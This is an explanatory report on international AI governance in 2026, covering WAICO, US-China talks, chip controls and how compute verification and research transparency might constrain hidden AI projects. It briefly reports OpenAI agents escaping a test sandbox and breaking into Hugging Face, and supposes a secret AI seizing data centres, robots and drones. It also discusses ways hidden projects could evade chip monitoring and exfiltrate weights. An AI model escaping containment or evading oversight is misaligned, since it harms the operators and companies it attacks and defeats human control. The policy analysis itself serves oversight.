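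The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has its headquarters in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no G7 or EU country. More countries joined later, including Iran, which agreed to join in August, as Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports. Some reports therefore give a higher membership figure. By November China's foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

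Neither organisation can compel its members to do much. Pax Silica rests on a declaration, and its real force comes from US law, which lets Washington refuse to license advanced chips whether or not the buyer has signed anything. WAICO rests on a treaty, but Daily Sabah found that it had no budget mechanism, no clear list of projects, and no binding standards for members to adopt in place of their own laws. The Jakarta Post writes that WAICO "binds no one". China was the first to ratify the treaty, and Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reports that a Russian decree accepting it took effect on 26 November. It is unclear whether the treaty itself is in force yet.

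WAICO could still shape how the world uses AI without having authority, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues. Xi has offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and an official who learns to run a tax office on Chinese software may well keep buying it. Daily Sabah calls the American approach conditionality and the Chinese one diffusion. Washington attaches terms to its technology, while Beijing spreads its own as widely as it can and gains influence from the people who come to depend on it.

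In principle a country could belong to both. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO shortly before the November summit in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Joining would have committed the United States to little, since WAICO sets no limits on AI. But Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports.

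Trump was more open to a deal with China alone. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him as saying after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. His objection to global oversight hurts the prospects for a UN-centred order, but it doesn't rule out the kind of bilateral agreement that Plan A and the halt treaty would start from.

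### Chips, minerals and conflicting laws

The split has gone furthest in hardware. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on the advanced chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Chinese companies are also ordering few of the H200 chips they are still allowed to import. TechRadar reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes this to China wanting to build its own supply. He has an interest in presenting the controls as successful, and the low orders could have other causes. If he is right, though, both countries are separating their supply chains, and Washington will have less leverage over China once Chinese companies no longer want the chips.

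China has its own leverage in rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It has suspended some of its limits on exporting them to the United States, but only until January, and US officials complain that supplies are still harder to get than China promised. The trade truce between the two countries ends on 10 January 2027. For now each government controls something the other needs, which gives both a reason to avoid a complete break, but also to find other suppliers quickly.

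American and Chinese laws may also be starting to conflict. On 30 November three US government bodies warned companies that if they complied with American sanctions or export controls, new Chinese regulations could allow their assets to be seized, and some managers might be unable to leave China. The Chinese commerce ministry replied that the regulations were not aimed at any country and accused Washington of double standards. If the American reading is correct, a company that trades in both countries could find it impossible to obey both governments. Some companies would then split into an American and a Chinese business without either government telling them to.

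### Countries that align layer by layer

Daily Sabah counted 63 states across the Pax Silica declaration, the statement on AI opportunity and the original WAICO agreement. The UN has 193 members, so about two thirds of the world's countries had signed none of the three. Even if none of WAICO's nine later members had already been counted, more than 120 countries would still be outside. The states that did sign look like two blocs, since Daily Sabah found only one, Kazakhstan, on both sides.

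Daily Sabah also argues that signatures are a poor guide to how countries behave, because AI has several layers, from minerals and energy through chips and models to law, and a country can depend on a different power at each. Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO and gets much of its digital technology from China, but it has also signed a $500 million rare-earth partnership with the United States. Kenya, another founding member, has a Microsoft data centre project and a strategic dialogue on AI with Washington, while the Chinese company Huawei helps train Kenyan officials.

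Kazakhstan goes further by belonging to both organisations. At WAICO's launch its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said the organisation could become a leading international institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In Daily Sabah's view, Kazakhstan can avoid choosing because it has critical minerals and lies on major transport routes.

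Suppose a Kazakh ministry sells minerals to an American buyer, fills a data centre with Nvidia chips, runs a Chinese open-weight model on them, and asks WAICO for advice on drafting an AI law. Washington has some control over the chips because it can restrict their export, and it might object if a Chinese company rented the spare capacity. Neither Washington nor Beijing could take back the model once the ministry had downloaded it. WAICO has no standard that the law would have to meet. These arrangements don't conflict with one another, and the ministry could keep them all for years.

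Kazakhstan would have to choose between Washington and Beijing if either made its help in one layer depend on what Kazakhstan did in another. Washington could refuse chips to countries that run Chinese models, for instance, or Beijing could buy minerals only from countries that use Chinese chips. García-Herrero mentions reports of an American warning that any country which signed the AI opportunity statement must stay out of the Chinese camp. Kazakhstan signed the statement and is still a member of WAICO, so the warning looks more like pressure than a rule so far.

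García-Herrero's "asymmetric fracture" explains why some layers split more easily than others. She compares AI with the internet, which governments divided at the surface, with firewalls and rules on where companies store data, but never at its base, because a network becomes more valuable as more people join it. Chips are easier to divide because officials can count them and stop them at a border. To ban a foreign open model, however, a government would have to police every developer who might be using it.

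Her argument holds better for older models than for the newest, which developers can keep closed and make hard to distil. A government might therefore be able to restrict access to the most important software for the short time that software was decisive, even if it later lost control.

Daily Sabah contrasts this layered alignment with the Cold War, when no country could belong to both NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The contrast is slightly overstated, because many countries joined neither alliance and some, such as India, took help from both sides. Their choices kept the world from dividing cleanly in two, but did not settle how the United States and the Soviet Union treated each other. Similarly, layered alignment today is good evidence that middle powers are not yet trapped in blocs, and it gives them some bargaining power, but it is little evidence of whether the United States and China will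 accept common rules.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. On 26 September the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

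Attaching the dialogue to trade talks would put it in a setting where officials from both countries already meet often and have worked out tariff cuts. But a quarrel about soybeans or chips could interrupt talks on AI safety, and either side could try to trade a safety measure for a commercial favour. AI is also harder to make progress on. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thinks both governments may prefer to start with agriculture, where they can show results quickly and build some trust.

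Bessent expected the two sides to use the dialogue on 10 November to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese agenda was more specific. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, cites a person involved in the negotiations and lists three subjects. First, the governments would try to agree on what counts as a major risk and how to grade it. Second, they would decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Third, China wanted more countries to have a voice.

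A duty to report within a fixed time, with a penalty for silence, would be a considerable step if the governments managed it, because it is much closer to a rule than to a conversation. By mid-November they had published nothing of the kind. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

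Two incidents from earlier in the year show why these details matter. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the United States would have to tell China about a similar attack on an American company, or only about one that threatened China. A hotline also cannot help with an incident that the responsible company has not noticed, and according to The Jakarta Post, a breach involving Anthropic in January went unnoticed until August.

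United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round was due on 27 November. There seems to be no public account of it, so it is unclear whether it took place that day or what it decided. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the dialogue from responding to accidents to preventing them. It would also bring the talks close to product regulation, where Trump's objections are strongest.

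The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after Shenzhen is also weaker than it might appear. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting refers to keeping AI under human control but mentions no limits on military systems. It is unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation and leave each strike to software, or would have to confirm every strike. Xi and President Biden set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more operations, which makes it harder to define.

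Rivals can do better than this on narrow problems. Under a maritime agreement, American and Chinese military officers meet regularly to review how both sides have followed rules for encounters at sea and in the air. They met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports, and a separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. These meetings are some of the best evidence that the two countries can maintain working rules while competing. But both crews can see when two ships come too close, whereas Chinese officials may know only what the US government chooses to tell them about an AI system that misbehaves inside an American data centre.

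### The United Nations and the companies

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence for governments, and the Dialogue gives every member state a place to discuss it. Neither can order a government to do anything. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that this is typical of international work on AI, where governments make commitments that no court can enforce and keep the important decisions for themselves. It also finds that documents from bodies such as the UN and the OECD describe a new age of AI as inevitable. Governments that accept this will probably spend more time on how to use the technology than on whether to limit it.

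WAICO does not compete directly with the UN. The WAICO agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that AI could not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Russia, a founding member of WAICO, also promotes its views in the Global Dialogue. A country can therefore be active in several of these bodies without accepting a limit in any of them.

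In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of them. Daily Sabah was still using that figure after WAICO's founding, which suggests that nobody has published an official update. If WAICO counted as an eighth initiative, the number would fall but stay above 80, because WAICO has only 38 members and some of them, such as China, already took part in several of the seven. Joining WAICO would also give a small country no control over what American or Chinese companies build.

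In September 2026 AI company leaders Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei made their own appeals for slower development. The Fletcher School's *Who Gets to Govern AI?* quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of international business, who doubts that companies can do this by themselves. He argues that they can agree on a code of conduct, but that enforceable protection would require them to reveal how their systems work, and they compete partly by keeping that secret. Later that month several American AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, which Microsoft and Amazon declined to join. Anthropic went further than a pledge and decided to delay its next training run, but it can reverse that decision at any time.

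### Talks, pledges and binding limits

People often group these arrangements together as AI governance, although they oblige governments and companies to do very different things.

| Arrangement | Kind | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | Talks | Nothing beyond meeting |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Reports and talks | Nothing |
| US–China incident channel | Pledge, with no published terms | Perhaps to report serious incidents |
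| Human control of military AI | Unwritten pledge | Unclear, because neither side has defined it |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge by companies | Nothing that the law enforces |
| Pax Silica | Declaration by governments | To cooperate on supply chains |
| WAICO | Treaty that creates an organisation | To cooperate on AI, without limits on it |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Companies that sell AI in the EU must follow its rules |
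| US chip controls and Chinese rare-earth controls | Binding national laws | Companies must not export what the laws restrict |

Everything the United States and China have done together is in the first half of the table. Each binding measure comes from a single government or the EU, acting without its rivals' agreement, and the export controls are partly meant to hold a rival back. The AI Act applies to American and Chinese companies when they do business in Europe, but it doesn't bind their governments. None of these measures sets a shared limit on how capable AI may become.

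Talks are still worth having. Governments cannot write a limit on dangerous AI before they agree on what is dangerous, and the Chinese agenda for November began with that question. Officials who know their counterparts may also be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But more meetings don't necessarily mean progress towards common rules, because the two presidents could meet four times a year and exchange testing methods while their countries keep racing.

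### How much of the definition already fits

The absence of effective common rules is the easiest part of the definition to confirm. Nothing Washington and Beijing have agreed on gives either a way to show that the other has broken it, and both remain free to train whatever AI models they like.

No power dominates, at least for now. The United States leads in models and chips, but China can still restrict rare earth exports, and Chinese buyers can turn down the chips they are offered. The United States and China both have advanced AI if that means today's best models, though China is some months behind. No country has publicly shown AI that can carry out research without people, so by that stricter definition the fractured world has not fully arrived.

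The growth of rival blocs is weaker evidence of fracture than it seems. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little and led hostile alliances, yet they signed treaties limiting their nuclear weapons. Two countries could also trade heavily, share customers and run each other's open models without agreeing on any rules for the AI systems that matter most. An AI agreement would still be possible with separate supply chains, though harder in some ways because each side would know less about the other's chips.

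It is unclear whether this situation will last, and the next few weeks offer only small clues. If the trade truce survived 10 January, that would show that the two governments still want to avoid a break. Published terms for the incident channel would be more useful if they defined a serious incident and set a deadline for reporting it. A government could still hide an incident, but if the other side found out, it could point to a specific broken promise.

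## How much a framework would have to cover

The United States and China have not agreed on a framework for limiting AI, so nobody has yet had to decide how much one would need to cover. It would not have to reach every country or every computer. The coverage needed depends on which states and companies must join, what share of the world's AI chips inspectors must know about, which activities must be limited, and how much other countries must gain to stay in. Strength in one of these areas can make up for weakness in another. For example, a framework that misses some chips could still hold for many years if the methods for using those chips improve slowly.

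### The states and companies that must join

A framework strictly needs only a few parties, because few places make advanced AI chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for checking compute because developers cannot build frontier AI without it and cannot easily hide it. Data and algorithms are much harder to monitor. The compute needed for frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade, a roughly millionfold increase.

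Few factories can make these chips. Astral Codex Ten names TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as examples. Governments that control such factories can decide who gets new chips, so they don't need the consent of everyone who might want to build AI. The 2020 survey of AGI research found programmes in 37 countries. If each country had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all 37 would agree about once in 4,000 attempts. The chance that all would agree is 26% for the six countries that together control most of the supply chain (the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan), and 64% for the United States and China alone.

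That last figure applies only if the other four chip-making places follow the two powers. Alexander expects them to, since he describes them as "client states kept on very short leashes". Taiwan is the hardest case because China claims the island, and a deal that sent Chinese inspectors into TSMC's factories might frighten Taiwan's government more than an AI race does.

The supply may also become less concentrated. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement cites a Reuters report that former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, built a prototype of such a machine in China in 2025. It had not yet made working chips, and the Chinese government was aiming for 2028. A Chinese machine would weaken the Netherlands' bargaining position and make it easier for China to leave an agreement and keep making chips. It would not add a necessary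 party, because China is one already.

Companies matter too, but a framework needs their consent less than that of governments. A government can order the chip designers, factories and data centre operators on its territory to cooperate, as the United States already does with export licences.

### The chips that inspectors must know about

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% for hidden projects. Kokotajlo gives a similar figure in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, who report that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare.

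The hidden project in the team's own scenario has about 0.25% of the world's computing power, well below 1.5%. According to an author's reply on the AI Futures Project announcement, the project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. The two percentages are consistent if the 1.5% applies to each country's own chips and China has about a sixth of the world's supply, though the author does not say so.

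On that reading, the same percentage of untraced chips would not pose the same risk in each country. If the United States had 150 million of the 200 million chips, its untraced 1.5% would be 2.25 million, more than four times as many as the hidden Chinese project has. China might reasonably ask for a limit on the number of missing chips instead.

Inspectors can locate chips by visiting data centres or by having the chips report their location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that visits could start immediately but require physical access. Location reports work remotely, but each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the hardware.

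Inspectors could ignore phones and home computers for now. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run split across many locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it still used advanced AI chips. The essay cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If training methods became 67 times as efficient, about 0.1% would be enough. That would still be millions of devices, but a criminal network that had infected that many might try to train a model on them.

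### How long hidden chips would take to matter

Suppose a government hides 1.5% of today's chips and never gets any more. To match what all of today's chips can do with today's methods, it would need methods about 67 times as efficient (1/0.015). If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, this takes ln 67 / ln *g* years. That is 3.8 years at a factor of three, the rate Scher and colleagues use, and 2.3 years at a factor of six. It would take ten years if the yearly factor fell to about 1.5.

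*Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, an online research summary, reports that the computing power required for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. At eight months, the requirement falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Across that range, the hidden chips would need between 2.5 and seven years. A factor of six a year is slightly faster than the fast end of the range, but it may be worth planning for now that AI does some of the research.

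A hidden project would probably gain less from algorithmic progress than the published rate suggests. The same summary says that this progress depends heavily on scale and that many innovations help little in small experiments. When researchers tested innovations from 2012 to 2023 at small scale, the combined gain was less than tenfold. But half a million H100s is a large cluster, so the shortfall may be modest for a government and much larger for a gang with a few hundred chips.

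Hidden projects would also not learn everything legal developers know. In the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, the AI Futures Project guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak if nearly all research were public, 47% if only edited reports left the data centres, and 14% if researchers could not leave either. The team calls these guesses very rough and says its members are not security experts. The table applies these percentages to the hidden 1.5%. It assumes the project discovers nothing itself, and that a 67% leak turns a threefold yearly gain into 3^0.67, or about 2.1.

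| Yearly gain in efficiency at the frontier | Everything leaks | 67% leaks | 47% leaks | 14% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 2.3 years | 3.5 years | 5 years | 17 years |
| 3 times | 3.8 years | 5.7 years | 8.1 years | 27 years |
| 1.5 times | 10 years | 15 years | 22 years | 74 years |

Slowing the improvement in methods can add more time than finding more hidden chips. If everything leaks and methods improve threefold a year, cutting the hidden share of chips from 1.5% to 0.15% adds only 2.1 years. Leaving the share at 1.5% but slowing the improvement to 1.5 times a year adds more than six.

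The AI Futures Project expects that a project using hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. In its scenario, the deal takes full effect in 2030, about a year before a race would have produced superintelligence. When a reader asked why the hidden project would need over ten years to do one year's work, the author replied that about half of the world's 200 million H100 equivalents would have been doing AI research in a race, 200 times as many as the hidden project has. The team's rule is that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, so one year's work would take the hidden project about 40 years. The team's shorter estimate must therefore already allow for better methods.

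A hidden project could copy new algorithms but not chips, so that estimate assumes that legal developers improve their AI mainly by adding chips and that regulators hold back new algorithms. It also assumes that nobody steals the weights of the best models and that the project cannot buy more chips. Even so, the estimate may overstate what the project could do, because chips wear out. One commenter thought that most would fail after about five years of use, which would cripple a project that needed ten.

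The table also leaves out ways a hidden project could speed up, such as making its own discoveries or training on the answers of legal AI systems. The project might not need to match today's whole stock of computing power, because nobody knows how much a dangerous AI requires. One commenter argued that a secretly built AI would be more dangerous under Plan A than in a world without a chip industry, since it could try to take over existing data centres, robots and drones. He thought it over 70% likely that spies would uncover a hidden project if governments had dismantled the chip industry. The calculation is therefore only a rough bound, and basing a framework on the ten-year figure would be a considerable risk.

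### The activities that the parties must limit

A framework could leave most uses of AI alone and concentrate on training and AI research. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would put the two in separate data centres. Some would only run approved models for customers, who could send any request. Others would allow training and experiments, and would get the closest monitoring because an intelligence explosion could start there.

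The rules for running AI would also depend on what the AI is used for. AI that does AI research would have to stay inside the research sites. AI that designs robots or chip-making equipment, or studies dangerous diseases, could run elsewhere if the operator kept records. Chatbots and AI for most office work could run without records, provided the model was less capable than the most advanced ones.

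According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo suggests an early step within the United States: requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and at most 20% for research. This would slow research at first, but a percentage cap is a weak limit because the amount allowed for research grows with the total. If a company's computing power doubled every year, the 20% allowed for research would exceed its entire current computing power after about 2.3 years.

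Inspectors would need to confirm that a site claiming to serve customers is not secretly training a model. Slow network links help. At ten megabytes a second, sending one full update of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, takes about 28 hours, and ordinary training exchanges updates far more often than that. Some training methods need less communication, so slow links would hinder cheating but not completely prevent it.

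Inspectors can also rerun a random sample of the declared work. If they check one task in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching a cheat who hides 1,000 forbidden tasks among the declared ones, and they will almost certainly catch one who hides 10,000. Training a large model takes far more computation than a few thousand small tasks, so a small sample can reveal hidden training.

This is partly why the estimated costs are low. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre. Inspectors' salaries and the cost of moving existing chips would presumably be extra.

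The cost estimate is for equipment that engineers have not finished. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that governments could add to existing data centres without exposing private data, but it is a working draft that invites readers to find mistakes. Even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, money would probably be a smaller obstacle than letting a rival's inspectors in.

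### Open or restricted research

Limits on chips become less useful as methods improve, so a framework also needs a rule about who may see new research. Publication lets outsiders check whether AI is safe, but it also helps hidden projects do more with fewer chips. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share of progress that leaks | Main cost |
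|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public, apart from model weights and some data | 67% | Hidden projects get most new methods |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site; others get edited reports | 47% | Few people can check safety claims |
| Algorithmic security | Only people who stay inside the data centre | 14% | Everyone else must trust the auditors |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, since there is none | No estimate | No new models |

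The AI Futures Project recommends total research transparency. Code and experiments would be open to anyone who asked, and members of the public could buy time on the same machines that company researchers use. To protect the model weights, each research site could send out only about one megabyte of data per second, and a copy of everything it sent would be public.

At that speed, transferring a terabyte of weights would take about 12 days if nothing else used the connection. For the theft to take decades, as Astral Codex Ten says it would, the model would have to be at least 600 times as large or the limit stricter. A thief would also have to disguise the weights as ordinary research, in public view.

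In *Total research transparency would be nice*, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra supports this openness and calls it the "beating heart" of Plan A, because the parties would mainly rely on it to decide what to regulate. Officials would have to judge which abilities are too dangerous and whether a company's argument for its model's safety is sound. At present, the people who know most about a new model work for the company that wants to release it. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could find errors, and many more people could do alignment research on the latest models.

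Openness might also reduce the incentive to take risks. Many researchers value AI that reasons in words, because people can read its reasoning and look for signs of deception. But a company might gain an advantage from AI whose reasoning people cannot read. If the company had to publish its method, rivals could copy it at once, so the company would have less reason to develop such AI.

The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, who objects to much of the plan, agrees that the public needs open and reproducible AI science. But openness has drawbacks besides leaks. The supplement warns that companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them, because they could not hide the results. It also expects leading AI companies and much of the US government to oppose a rule that helps their competitors.

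A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement argues for restricting the publication of advanced AI research. The commenter thinks researchers will probably discover a much better algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Once it was public, inspecting large data centres could not contain it. The commenter notes that Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success, and argues that most technical progress comes from people giving ideas away. The United States has restricted what experts may publish about military radar and nuclear weapons since the Second World War. The commenter would similarly limit advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories.

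Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks. Another participant objected that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's research, both governments would learn of the dangerous algorithm, and those two governments are the best able to run it in secret. Restrictions would keep the algorithm from criminals and smaller states, but not from the governments most likely to cheat. The commenter who wanted restrictions accepted that this would still be very bad, and valued them mainly for the delay.

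The disagreement depends partly on whether small groups can make such a discovery. A reader who defended the plan attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to methods that need large amounts of computing power. If that is right, publication helps small groups much less than it helps a government with a large hidden cluster. But if the next important idea needs few chips, even a complete record of the world's chips would not be enough.

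Whether total transparency helps hidden projects more than filtered transparency also depends on how much openness slows research. Suppose that under filtered transparency methods become twice as efficient each year and 47% of that progress leaks. Under total transparency 67% would leak, but hidden projects would get no more help if methods became only about 1.6 times as efficient each year. The AI Futures Project hopes that companies will invest less in methods they cannot keep to themselves. Critics reply that companies still benefit from being first, and that the chance to publish attracts good researchers. A member of the project's team conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

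Regulation may not be able to do that much. One commenter imagines a US agency with 200 staff that hears of a risky new method in India. By the time the agency raises the matter, companies elsewhere have copied the method. He doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. If that cut the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.7 times, a hidden 1.5% would need about 11 years with a 67% leak, which is barely consistent with the team's estimate of more than a decade.

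A framework could begin with filtered reports and open its research later, but it could not do the reverse, because nobody can take back a published algorithm. That favours starting with some restrictions when it is unclear how dangerous a method is. But a small group of auditors might then miss a flaw that outsiders would have caught, and that mistake could be just as permanent.

### What outsiders would need

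Countries outside the agreement need a reason not to undermine it. Suppose a country that makes an essential part for chip factories expects a benefit worth 10 if it stays in. If it leaves and sells to any buyer, it gets 14 if it escapes punishment and 2 if the members cut off its supply of chips. With an even chance of punishment, leaving is worth 8 on average, so the country stays. If the chance of punishment falls to one in four, leaving is worth 11, and the members must offer more than 11 to keep it.

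Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how large these benefits would have to be. They would probably vary widely between countries. The Netherlands could demand a lot because the members need its chipmaking machines. A country with no part in the supply chain has less to bargain with, but it could still host a hidden data centre or shelter researchers who wanted to avoid the rules. Strict control of new chips would make both options less valuable, which would reduce the benefits the members need to offer.

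Open research would benefit outsiders by helping their companies catch up. If the members kept research secret to stop hidden projects, they might have to offer other countries more money, more access to AI or more data centres instead.

Money might not satisfy a government that fears losing all influence. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement imagines small states threatening to release biological weapons if the United States and China try to lock in their dominance. The case is extreme, but inspecting chips would do little to prevent it. A vote on the rules might do more than a share of the wealth, but Plan A gives countries other than these two very little voting power.

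## How quickly a framework would have to be in place, and how long it must last

Even a framework that covered the right countries and chips would fail if it took effect after an intelligence explosion, or collapsed before anyone had learned to align superintelligence. Governments usually need years to agree on limits and bring them into force, while AI companies release better models every few months. This mismatch matters more if dangerous AI arrives soon, and forecasters disagree about whether it will arrive next year or much later.

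### How long governments have taken before

| Agreement | First serious proposal | Signed | In force | Years from proposal to signature | Years from proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958, by Ireland at the UN | 1968 | 1970 | 10 | 12 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968, at disarmament talks in Geneva | 1993 | 1997 | 25 | 29 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983, by the Nordic countries | 1987 | 1989 | 4 | 6 |
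| EU AI Act | 2021, by the European Commission | 2024 | 2024 | 3 | 3 |

The starting dates are debatable. The Montreal Protocol took 13 years to reach signature if counted from 1974, when chemists first warned about the ozone layer, but only nine months if counted from the start of formal talks on the protocol.

The AI Act was quick because the EU already had a parliament and a council that could make law for every member state, so no national parliament had to ratify it. The United States and China have no common legislature. Even at this speed, the technology changed faster than the law could be written. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Commission published its draft, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through.

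The Montreal Protocol is a more useful precedent. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they had substitutes to sell. Negotiators kept the first step modest by requiring members to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s, and they let members tighten that target later without a new treaty. The protocol took effect once 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so a few reluctant governments could not hold it up. An AI framework could copy all of these features except the substitutes.

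Disagreement over inspections did much to slow the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union resisted compulsory visits to its sites until the late 1980s, and the convention then needed 65 ratifications to take effect. The delay is a discouraging precedent for AI, since every framework with real limits depends on inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is more encouraging, because most of the ten years it took were spent on disputes that the two superpowers had to settle first. Once the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, the treaty opened for signature within 11 months.

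Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty in 2025. If that counted as the proposal, a treaty that moved at the Montreal Protocol's pace would be signed in 2029 and take effect in 2031. But governments made the proposals in the table, and no government has yet proposed a treaty that limits how capable AI may become.

### Work that can start before anyone signs

Astral Codex Ten estimated that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, gives a slightly more cautious estimate, that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. That estimate covers both developing and installing special hardware, and is based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The report also finds that governments could check some agreements with existing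 hardware, so a first deal would not have to wait.

Suppose talks take two years, building the equipment takes two, ratification takes one and installation takes one. Done one after another, these steps take six years. They take three if engineers build the equipment during the talks and data centre owners install it while legislatures debate ratification. The durations are guesses, but working in parallel would save a lot of time under almost any others.

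Either government could start much of this alone. It could pay for the equipment, list the chips on its own territory, train inspectors, and pass domestic limits that its rival could later match. But neither side would trust equipment that the other had built in private, so engineers from both countries would need to examine the design early, before their governments had agreed on anything else. The talks are harder to shorten, because negotiators cannot set a limit until they agree on what to measure.

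### How fast AI is changing

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. An AI with a two-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months. More recently they have doubled about every four months, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put growth early this year at about tenfold a year, which is slightly faster. The table shows what each rate would mean over two years of talks, starting with an AI that can do 16-hour tasks.

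| Doubling time | Growth over two years | Length of task at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | About a month of full-time work |
| 4 months | 64-fold | About six months |
| 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | 100-fold | Nearly ten months |

If diplomats began negotiating when an AI assistant could work for two days, assistants would be able to work for months by the time they signed an agreement. They would do better to write rules that adjust as AI improves than rules that describe current models.

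Extrapolating these rates very far would be a mistake. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took ten years to reach signature. If the horizon doubled every four months for that long, it would grow a billionfold, to tasks that would take a person millions of years. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent burst to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase spending on this very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it became a large part.

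### Why task length is a poor measure of power

METR has trouble measuring how well models do on the longest tasks. It sets a task's difficulty by having people complete it, which is expensive when the task takes weeks. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its collection had too few tasks of that length. If only five tasks are that long, one more success raises a model's score on them by 20 percentage points. The title of METR's November update describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks, but it relies on estimates of how long people would need for them (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

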